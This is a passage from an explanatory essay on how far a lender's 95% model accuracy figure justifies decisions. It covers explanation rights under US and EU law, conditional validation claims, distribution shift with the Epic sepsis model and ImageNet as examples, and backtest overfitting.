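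| NIST's principle | What it would mean for the taxi driver |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The lender gives her some reason or evidence for the refusal |
| Meaningful | She can understand it |
| Explanation accuracy | The model really did use her three-month average |
| Knowledge limits | The system gives no answer where it was not designed to work or is not confident enough |

Under the last principle, she might not have been refused, because a model that does no better than chance on applicants with irregular incomes should arguably have passed her application to a person.

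### What the law requires

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an applicant to give reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, set out the rules in a circular about complex algorithms, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The reasons must be specific, be the principal ones, and describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

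The first letter would clearly fall short, because the model's accuracy is even less of a specific reason than the applicant's own score. The second letter would probably be adequate if the model had used that figure. But the regulation requires less than some supporters of reasons want, since the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the model marks people down for the age of their car, the lender must say so, but it need not explain what the car's age has to do with repaying a loan. The official commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, as Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) notes.

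The 2022 circular added that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its model is too complicated to understand. A lender may use post-hoc explanations, but it must be able to check that they are accurate, which the CFPB warned might be impossible for some models. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) dealt with the checklists in the regulation's sample forms, which include a box for temporary or irregular employment. If the model had marked the taxi driver down for her recent income, the lender could not tick that box just because it was the closest match.

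CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law centre, counts 67 withdrawn documents and explains how lawyers can still use them in court. The withdrawal covered guidance, so the duty to give specific reasons remains in Regulation B, but lenders no longer have the agency's explicit statement of how that duty applies to opaque models.

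The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. As Taylor notes, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed the customer's creditworthiness as inadequate.

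The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. An accuracy figure would not meet this standard because the customer could not learn from it which personal data the company used or how.

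The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The taxi driver, for example, could be told that the model would have accepted her with an average income of 1,900. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person. Paying off 1,000 dollars of debt may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another.

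Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide this right. The Act deals with accuracy separately. It requires suppliers of high-risk systems to state their accuracy in the instructions they give to users such as the lender. Passing this figure on to the taxi driver would not explain the system's role or the decision.

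It is not certain when she could start relying on Article 86. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is not in the same chapter of the Act as those duties, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system in their chapter, so December 2027 is the safer date to assume.

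### Whether human reasons are any better

A good deal of psychological research supports the objection that human reasons are unreliable too. Phillips and colleagues, who propose standards for machines, reviewed this research and found that people do poorly by the same standards. People often seem to decide first and find reasons afterwards. In studies of "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had not made. Asking people to explain their reasoning can even make their judgements worse. If a loan officer's stated reasons may be inventions, it seems odd to reject a more accurate model because it gives no reasons.

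One reply is to demand reasons from both people and machines. *Explanation and agency* (2022) defends the "symmetry thesis" that people have a general moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect them and that they do not understand, whether a person or a machine makes the choice. Vredenburgh similarly thinks that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people.

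This reply works even if a reason does not reveal what went on in the decision-maker's head, because the taxi driver does not need to know that. If a human loan officer writes that her income is too low, she can send in her tax return whether or not income was his real concern. The reason commits the lender to a claim about her that somebody else can check, and to a rule that it should also apply to other applicants.

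By contrast, a made-up reason is useless or harmful for finding faults in a model. A model's reasons are easier to check than a loan officer's, because the lender can change one detail of the application, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. The lender can't do the same with a loan officer who remembers the first application. Experiments can test whether the available methods recover a model's real reasons.

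## The view that a past test supports only a conditional claim

Many safety engineers, medical statisticians and bank supervisors would say that the lender's 95% is incomplete because it describes the model's performance on only one set of past borrowers. Before anyone can rely on the figure, the lender has to say which applicants the model will assess, for how long and for what purpose, and what would make the figure obsolete. The historical test supports part of this longer claim, and the lender needs other evidence for the rest.

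### What the lender could claim

Suppose the lender writes this:

> When a loan officer uses the model to look for likely defaults, the model will be wrong about no more than 5.5% of applicants who have regular incomes and pass the lender's existing checks. The claim holds for twelve months. It lapses sooner if the lender changes the model, changes how it records income, or starts to attract a different kind of customer, or if unemployment rises by more than two percentage points.

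The 5.5% comes from the test. Without the 200 borrowers with irregular income, the model was wrong about 400 of 9,800 loans, or 4.1%, and Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of about 1.4 percentage points. The lender excluded that group after seeing how poorly the model did on it, so ideally it would confirm the figure on new loans. The test provides much less support for the other parts of the claim.

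| Part of the claim | What the historical test contributes | What else the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Nearly all of the support | Assurance that the test loans played no part in building the model |
| Population | A sample of such borrowers from the past | A comparison of new applicants with the tested borrowers |
| Period | Little, though an out-of-time test helps | Regular checks once the model is in use |
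| Use | Nothing about what loan officers do with a prediction | A trial with loan officers |
| Conditions that end the claim | Almost nothing | Knowledge of lending and of what the model relies on |

This claim doesn't cover the taxi driver because her income is irregular. The lender therefore can't use the model's good test score to justify refusing her, and a loan officer has to assess her on other grounds. Safety engineers write arguments of this kind for railways and nuclear plants and call them safety cases.

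### Failures too rare to test for

A test of 10,000 loans is large enough to measure an error rate of around 5%, but far too small for failures that must almost never happen, such as the lender's software giving one applicant another applicant's result. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than one decision in a million requires about 3 million cases without a failure. A lender that decides 100,000 applications a year would need 30 years of them. If one failure turned up, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million cases. The lender could invent millions of applications and run them overnight, but the result would then depend on whether the invented cases resembled real ones, including the unusual ones that cause failures.

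The most critical aircraft systems must meet a far stricter requirement of no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing cannot show that a system meets it. By the same calculation, the test would take 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take over 340 years.

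Engineers had hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and did so independently, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But in experiments, separately written programs had often failed on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli pointed out that showing that the versions were independent enough would take as much testing as showing the reliability directly.

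Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. Take an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, treating all rates as equally likely, and then watches it run for T hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

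T / (T + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the observer should give the system only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. To be 99% sure, she would need to have seen 99,000 clean hours. Likewise, after 10,000 clean decisions, the lender should think it about as likely as not that the next 10,000 will be clean. Anyone more confident is relying on something besides the test, such as the simplicity of the program or the care its engineers took. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence counts but doubted it could close a gap as large as the one in aviation.

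In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the company would have to wait for nearly 100 deaths. A much larger fleet could cover the distance sooner, but only after someone had decided that the cars were safe enough for public roads. Changing the software during the test also weakens the evidence, because a different version drove the earlier miles.

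All three papers treat testing as necessary. Where the lender can't show that a failure is rare, it should make the failure less harmful, for example by having a person confirm the applicant's identity before any letter goes out.

### "Validated" models in medicine

Medical researchers often call a model "validated", which sounds permanent. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls the term ill defined and notes that people may wrongly take it to mean that a model is approved for clinical use. Many models perform poorly even after some form of validation. When performance declines, the model's calibration, the agreement between its predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs, is more likely to suffer than its ability to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

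*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can validate a model once and for all. Patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time, so a good result at one hospital is evidence about that hospital at that time.

The lender's claim lapses if the lender changes how it records income. Suppose the income figures in its test loans came from payslips, and it later lets applicants type in the figure themselves. Even if the applicants are the same sort of people as before, "income" now means something slightly different, and the model has never been tested on the new version.

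If Van Calster and colleagues are right, it makes little sense to ask whether a model is valid in general. A hospital can ask whether the model works for its own patients, and it will have to check again later. Repeated checks take more work than certifying the model once, and a small hospital may have too few cases for a precise answer.

### Where an analysis can go wrong

A claim also needs support because a good deal happens before anyone runs the test. Broderick and colleagues divide a data analysis into four steps and describe how trust can break down at each of them:

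1. People turn a goal in the real world into a set of data.
2. They turn the goal into a mathematical problem.
3. They choose an algorithm to solve it.
4. They run the algorithm with particular code.

The lender's held-out test is good at finding mistakes in the last two steps. If a bug scrambles the model's predictions, the score will usually fall. The test is much worse at finding mistakes in the first step, because the lender made the same choices for the test loans as for the training loans. If the lender counts one late payment as a default, it does so in both sets, and the model can score 95% at predicting single late payments, which the lender doesn't much care about.

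The studies of small loans that Broderick and colleagues discuss required many such choices. Researchers had to decide, for example, whether a family's goats in rural Mexico counted as consumption or investment. All seven studies measured business profits, but only five measured household consumption. At the second step, choosing to estimate the average effect of the loans also matters, because the average can be positive even when only a few people benefit and some are worse off.

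Their other example is a forecast of the 2020 US presidential election for *The Economist*. The forecasters had to specify how polling errors in each of the 50 states related to errors in the others. They had far too little data to estimate this, so they relied on strong assumptions, some of which were flawed. They found the flaws by noticing that some of the model's ranges looked implausible, months before there was an election result to score the model against. In some cases they noticed only after the forecast had gone live, and they had to change the model and explain the changes publicly.

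### What bank supervisors ask for

US bank supervisors have built this approach into their guidance. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly replaced the model risk guidance that banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's letter, SR 26-2, and its predecessor, SR 11-7, divide model validation into the same three parts.

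- *Conceptual soundness* concerns the model's design, assumptions and data. Where reviewing the theory behind a model is impractical, a bank may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.
- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what actually happened, and includes backtesting.
- *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

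These correspond fairly well to the lender's claim. Outcomes analysis supports the error rate, a review of the design helps the lender choose the conditions, and monitoring shows whether those conditions still hold. Monitoring is difficult for loans because a borrower with a three-year loan may default in the thirtieth month, long after a twelve-month claim has expired. The lender would have to watch for earlier signs, such as missed payments and changes in applicants' incomes.

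The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also say that a sound model with accurate outputs can be high-risk if a bank misuses it, and that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. They advise people who use a model's output to learn its limitations and supplement it with other information.

The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. According to FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the guidance generally does not apply to banks with assets of $30 billion or less, unless they have significant exposure to model risk.

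It also excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which can act on its own, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the agencies promised to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, and no news of its publication had appeared by early December. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' information technology.

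The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the US government's new term for AI. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and creates no new requirements for banks. Examiners are to consider what would happen if a system failed and how much it can do without a person. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents (OCC, 2026).

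The framework comes close to the conditional claim in places. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down what a system is and is not designed to do, and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank may also monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validation at a single point in time may not be enough for systems that can give different answers to the same input or that a supplier can change. For example, a chatbot's test results may no longer apply after the supplier updates it.

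*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, with requirements in proportion to the risk. It covers AI, with no exception for generative systems. An institution must keep a record of each significant model's approved uses, limitations and next review date. Reviewers independent of the developers should reassess a model if its data change significantly or its performance falls below a set threshold. The accompanying letter adds that institutions should set their own criteria for when a model that keeps learning has changed enough to matter.

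The lender's written claim would fit into OSFI's record almost unchanged. US guidance recommends much of the same work but gives banks more freedom to decide whether and how to do it. Neither supervisor treats a good backtest as sufficient.

### Objections to conditional claims

People who want reasons for each decision can object that nobody can list all the conditions a test result depends on. In 2020, governments and banks in many countries let borrowers pause their loan payments because of the pandemic. Few lenders would have thought to write beforehand that their claims about a model would no longer hold if missed payments stopped being a sign of trouble. A lender that relies on its list may feel safer than it is, because the list may omit the condition that matters.

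A useful condition is one that somebody can check before the outcomes are known, such as the level of unemployment or whether the lender has changed how it records income. The condition "if nothing important changes" would make the lender's claim almost empty, because whenever the model did badly, the lender could say that something important must have changed.

The lender can also watch for the effects of changes it has not thought of. If the share of applicants the model expects to default suddenly doubles, something is probably wrong, even if nobody yet knows what. This check will catch some of those changes but miss any that leave the predictions looking normal. The objection therefore seems right, but it also applies to the alternatives. A measured record depends on the same unlisted conditions and comes with no list at all, and an explanation of one decision doesn't show that the model's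 rule will still work next year.

Defenders of the measured record worry instead that if the conditions never run out, a cautious reviewer can always ask for one more study. Meanwhile, loan officers will keep making decisions, and nobody has measured how often they are wrong. If they are right 90% of the time and the model would be right 95% of the time, delay means 5,000 extra mistakes for every 100,000 applications. Kalra and Paddock faced a similar problem with self-driving cars, because human drivers keep killing people while engineers test the alternative. They concluded that some uncertainty about the cars would remain whatever the developers did, and they wanted regulation that could adapt as evidence came in.

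Supervisors allow for this. The US agencies accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, if the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and applies suitable controls, such as restricting its use. OSFI lets institutions approve a model with known weaknesses if they have safeguards or can justify using it anyway. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a request for comments on technology examinations in which the FDIC asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments.

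The lender could do the same by using the model only for small loans to people with regular incomes and widening the claim as results come in. Delay is a problem, but it comes from demanding that every condition be settled before the model makes its first decision, which the conditional view does not require. US banks can depart from the guidance without criticism, so the more likely problem there is that a bank writes down its conditions and then nobody checks them.

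## Whether future cases resemble the tested ones

The lender's 95% may not hold for applicants who differ from the borrowers in its test. Statisticians call such a difference between the tested cases and those in use *distribution shift*. Proponents of all three views have to allow for it, but they disagree about how often it is large enough to matter and whether anyone can detect it before losses occur.

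### Three kinds of change

X is what the lender knows about an applicant, and Y is whether she repays. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses standard definitions of three kinds of change, which often occur together.

| What changes | Technical name | Example | Can the lender see it before new loans go bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs, P(X) | Covariate shift | More taxi drivers apply, each as likely to repay as before | Yes, in the applications |
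| The base rate of outcomes, P(Y) | Label shift | A competitor lures away reliable borrowers, so defaults make up a larger share | Only indirectly |
| The relation between input and outcome, P(Y given X) | Concept drift | The same application now carries a higher risk of default | No |

The lender can work out the effect of a change of mix in advance, because overall accuracy is just the accuracy for each group weighted by the group's share. In the test, borrowers with irregular income made up 2% of the total:

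0.98 × 95.9% + 0.02 × 50% = 95.0%

If the lender advertises to taxi drivers and seasonal workers until they make up 20% of applicants, and nothing else changes, this becomes

0.80 × 95.9% + 0.20 × 50% = 86.7%

The model is no worse at judging either group than before. The lender's uncertainty also grows, because the 50% figure comes from only 200 borrowers and could be off by about 10 points. An error that size hardly mattered when their group made up 2% of applicants, but at 20% it could move the total by about 2 points.

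Suppose the share of borrowers who default doubles from 12.2% to 24.4%, but defaulters still look like past defaulters on paper, and repayers like past repayers. The model still catches about 70% of defaulters and still wrongly flags 1.6% of repayers, so its accuracy falls to 91.6%. Among the borrowers it expects to repay, the share who default rises from 4% to 8.8%. The lender will not know the new default rate for months or years, but it will notice that the model now predicts default for 18.4% of applicants instead of 10%. The lender could calculate the new default rate from that figure if it were sure that nothing else had changed, but a change in the mix of applicants could also produce 18.4%.

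A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is the hardest to detect. If a lender's loans have variable interest rates and rates rise sharply, borrowers with the same incomes and debts as before will default more often. The applications and the model's predictions will look the same as before, so the lender will discover the change only when borrowers stop paying.

### The Epic sepsis model

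Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat if doctors recognise it early. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which measures how well the model ranks patients with sepsis above the rest.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis.

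In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between Michigan's and Epic's results mainly to what each side measured, rather than to differences between their patients. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted. A model can do well on that test by relying on signs that doctors are already treating the patient. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and ignored scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's analysis measured something less useful to hospitals, but did not think it was wrong.

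Location also seems to matter. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the sepsis model, for an AUC of 0.65. In one of these studies, AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single network. Patel and colleagues also found that Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care, performed about as well as Epic reported, with a pooled AUC of 0.79 against Epic's 0.80. But the results for individual groups of patients ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so a hospital that relied on the average could have been badly wrong about how well the model worked for its own patients.

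In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. Epic's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
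|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four, so a hospital choosing between them could have relied on results from elsewhere, but it could not have copied another hospital's alert threshold. Michigan had to set its threshold as low as 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. These results may also slightly overstate the model's performance, since doctors saw its alerts and may have responded by ordering some of the tests and antibiotics that count towards a sepsis diagnosis.

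Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They trained the second version on patients from early 2023 at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, and ran it on 198,494 encounters in 2024. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis they used. The definition therefore mattered about as much as the health system did in the other study. They found no decline during the five-and-a-half-month test.

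### Models that age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked at what happens when people go on using a model without retraining it. They collected 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and tried four common types of model on each. In each of many thousands of simulations, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some number of days later. They then calculated

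relative error at age d = (mean squared error d days after training) / (mean squared error at training time)

A value of 2 means the error has doubled. The models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, although all of them predicted well at first.

That percentage includes slow declines as well as sudden failures. On one weather dataset, a neural network predicted well for about a year and then deteriorated quickly, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate for several years. A test on the first nine months after training would not have revealed the neural network's later decline.

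Vela and colleagues show that two models with equally good records can age very differently on the same data. They chose datasets without abrupt changes and concluded that changes in the data cannot fully explain ageing. This conclusion seems too strong, because they checked for abrupt changes in the quantity the models were predicting, which would not reveal a gradual change in how the inputs relate to that quantity.

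Retraining a model helps when cases change, but less than one might hope. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) follows fraud-detection models through four successive periods, using F1, a score that combines the share of frauds a model catches with the share of its alerts that are right. F1 fell by 24% to 30% between the first period and the last. Retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the model that was not updated, but they declined too. The steepest fall came as the fraud rate dropped from 3.49% to 3.13%. Rarer fraud makes each alert slightly less likely to be right, even if the model itself has not become worse, but this small change can explain only part of the decline.

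*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that a falling score can mean that the model is out of date or that the cases have become harder for any model. The lender will make more mistakes either way, but retraining helps only if the model is out of date. Running an old model and an updated one on the same new cases can help separate the two causes. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) used this method to compare a model trained once, in January 2012, with a copy updated every month, and the gap between them widened over time. In the fraud study, the gap was much smaller than the overall decline, which suggests that stale training data were not the main problem there.

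### Rankings and levels

Changes can also be too subtle to notice. Researchers had used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded to the same website at around the same time, and had workers on the same online platform check the labels under the same instructions.

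Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, whereas chance could account for only about 1 point in either direction. But the order of the models barely changed. The original winner came third, the model that had been fourth came first, and the two at the bottom stayed where they were. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

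A model that had been 10 points better than another on the old photographs was about 11 points better on the new ones. If researchers had merely been tuning their models to the old test, the later models should have lost the most accuracy on the new photographs, but they lost slightly less than the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder than the old ones.

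Part of the drop in accuracy may come from how the researchers chose the new photographs. They matched new photographs to old ones by the share of workers who agreed with the label, but they asked only about ten workers per photograph, so some ambiguous photographs will have got a high share by luck. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) tests this explanation by reducing the number of workers to five, which increased the drop from 12 points to 14. Few people who relied on an ImageNet score would have thought to list the number of workers per photograph among the conditions it depended on.

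More recent work mostly supports the same pattern, with important exceptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports substantial evidence that ImageNet scores rank models correctly for a broad range of image-classification tasks, but also that error rates often differ a lot between closely related tests. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) describes a contest for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. In its planning part, the teams' rankings on public and hidden tasks were correlated, but their scores on the hidden tasks were 11.3 points lower on average. Teams tuning their agents to the public tasks could explain some of that gap. The paper also cites a comparison of six agent benchmarks in which the correlation between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order.

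*Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) ranks models that analyse video from cameras that patients swallow. The models' ranking on the original dataset predicted their ranking well on one outside dataset but poorly on another. Nobody could have known in advance which of the two a new hospital's videos would resemble.

Rankings may also be less stable over long periods. Holzinger and Colletti trained models on school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013, on online reviews and on summaries of scientific papers, and tested them on both earlier and later material. The kinds of model that were most accurate within the training period lost accuracy fastest afterwards, while models built on general-purpose pretrained networks were less accurate at first but declined more slowly. Holzinger and Colletti think this is because the details that best separate the classes are often those that change most.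 In Recht's experiment, by contrast, the new photographs came from the same period as the old ones, and the best models lost slightly less accuracy than the rest.

The lender can usually choose the right model for next year by comparing the two models' test scores. But it also uses the 95% score to set interest rates and decide how much money to put aside for losses. If both models score eight points lower then, the lender will have chosen the right one but may still have priced its loans too low.

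### Testing on later periods and at other sites

An out-of-time test measures some of this loss directly. The developer can make it more realistic by leaving a gap between the training and test data, since lenders rarely start using a model the day after the last training case. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of retail-bank customers, leaves a three-month gap, mainly to prevent leakage.

If the lender has enough years of data, it can repeat the test from several starting dates. Suppose accuracy ranges from 91% to 96% across ten yearly tests. The lender would do better to plan around that range than around 95% plus or minus 1.4 points, because Hoeffding's margin covers only random sampling variation within one pool of loans, not differences between one year's pool and the next.

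Tests at several sites, which doctors call *external validation*, do the same for differences between places. They can also give some warning about the future. For example, a hospital whose patients are getting older can check how the model performs at a hospital whose patients are already old.

Periods and sites are scarce. The second Epic study had 227,091 encounters but only four health systems, which gives only four observations for predicting the result at a fifth. The lender has the same problem with years. By the calculation behind the rule of three, ten good years in a row are compatible with about a one-in-four chance of a bad year, even if the lender made a million loans each year.

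### Changes without a precedent

That calculation also assumes that next year is a random draw from the same collection of years. If interest rates were low throughout the ten years, the lender's tests don't show how the model does when rates are high. Adding more years would help only if rates were high in some of them. The lender could calculate the effect of a change in the mix of groups because the test had measured the model's accuracy for each group. It can't do that if the relation between income and default changes, because nobody has yet seen how loans turn out under the new relation. It can invent a scenario, but the result will depend on its assumptions.

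Models sometimes cope with conditions outside their experience. Traditional weather forecasts solve the equations of atmospheric motion, and *Beyond the record* (2026) notes that these equations don't change when the weather passes a historical record. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, so there was reason to doubt that they could forecast record heat. A global study by Zhang and colleagues earlier in 2026 found that they underestimated it.

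Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, think that study made an unfair comparison. Its AI models gave a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, which will nearly always be too low when a record is broken. Wessel and colleagues instead tested AI models that produce a range of forecasts, using temperatures from 2022 that exceeded the local maximum for 1979 to 2017. The leading physics-based system's forecasts were all too low for 39% to 45% of these records, compared with 9% to 17% for one AI model and 11% to 21% for the other. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based system's figure to 9% to 16%, but the AI models still did better on overall measures of how well they predicted extremes.

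This is good evidence against the claim that a model must fail as soon as it leaves the range of its data. But it covers only one year, and the laws of physics were the same in 2022 as in 1979. The lender cannot be sure that the link between income and repayment will stay the same. Also, no one could have scored the forecasts before the records were broken.

The problem is worse for chatbots, because what a user types next depends partly on what the chatbot just wrote. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that past conversations therefore cannot establish what governs future ones. It recommends that regulators require developers to state which tasks, users, languages and model versions their evidence covers. Such a statement would be much the same as the lender's conditional claim.

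Knowing the model's reasons could give the lender an earlier warning. If a loan officer knows that the model compares income with the monthly payment at today's interest rate, she can see before anyone defaults that a rise in rates will cause trouble. But an explanation that the lender checked last year may not describe the model it is using now. When Vela and colleagues retrained a model of hospital waiting times on different three-month periods, the patient's age sometimes raised the prediction, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference.

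## How repeated trials on the same history inflate results

Even if next year's cases were like last year's, a test score could mislead, because developers usually try more than one model. An old investment fraud illustrates the problem. An adviser emails 10,240 people a forecast for next month's stock market, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. When the month ends, he drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats the trick with the rest. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row, and they may be ready to hand him their savings.

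In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) compare this to a researcher who tries many trading strategies on the same past prices and reports only the best backtest. The researcher usually means no harm, but an investor who sees that backtest is in the same position as the ten people. The record is accurate, but she can't judge it without knowing how many strategies failed. Finance researchers call this *backtest overfitting*, which means tuning a strategy to the accidents of one stretch of history.

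### Why investors have a worse problem than the lender

Suppose the lender tries 20 versions of its model on the same 10,000 test loans, and all 20 are truly 95% accurate. Luck typically moves each score by about 0.2 percentage points, so if the versions make their mistakes independently, the best will score about 95.4%. With a million such versions, the best would still score only about 96.1%. In practice the effect would be smaller, because different versions get many of the same loans wrong. (It can be larger if the developer uses each score to design the next version.)

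Luck affects a trading strategy's returns far more than it affects the lender's results. Competition between investors wears down any profit that is easy to predict, so what remains is small compared with daily price changes. The lender can also collect another 10,000 loans if it waits long enough, while researchers worldwide test their ideas on the same 2008 financial crisis and have no way to collect another.

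### The best of 45 worthless strategies

Investors usually compare strategies by the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of those excess returns. A strategy that earns 9% a year with 10% volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 when government bills pay 4%.

Suppose a strategy has no skill, so that its true Sharpe ratio is zero. Its measured ratio over y years will still vary around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. Over five years that is 0.45. Recording returns every hour instead of every day doesn't reduce it, so the researcher needs more years. If she tries N independent strategies of this kind and keeps the best, Bailey and colleagues give this approximation for the annual Sharpe ratio she should expect to see:

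expected best ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For 45 strategies, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.010 and 2.401, so the bracket is 0.423 × 2.010 + 0.577 × 2.401, or about 2.24. Dividing this by the square root of the five years, also about 2.24, gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1.0, even though all 45 strategies are worthless.

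The same formula gives these results for other cases.

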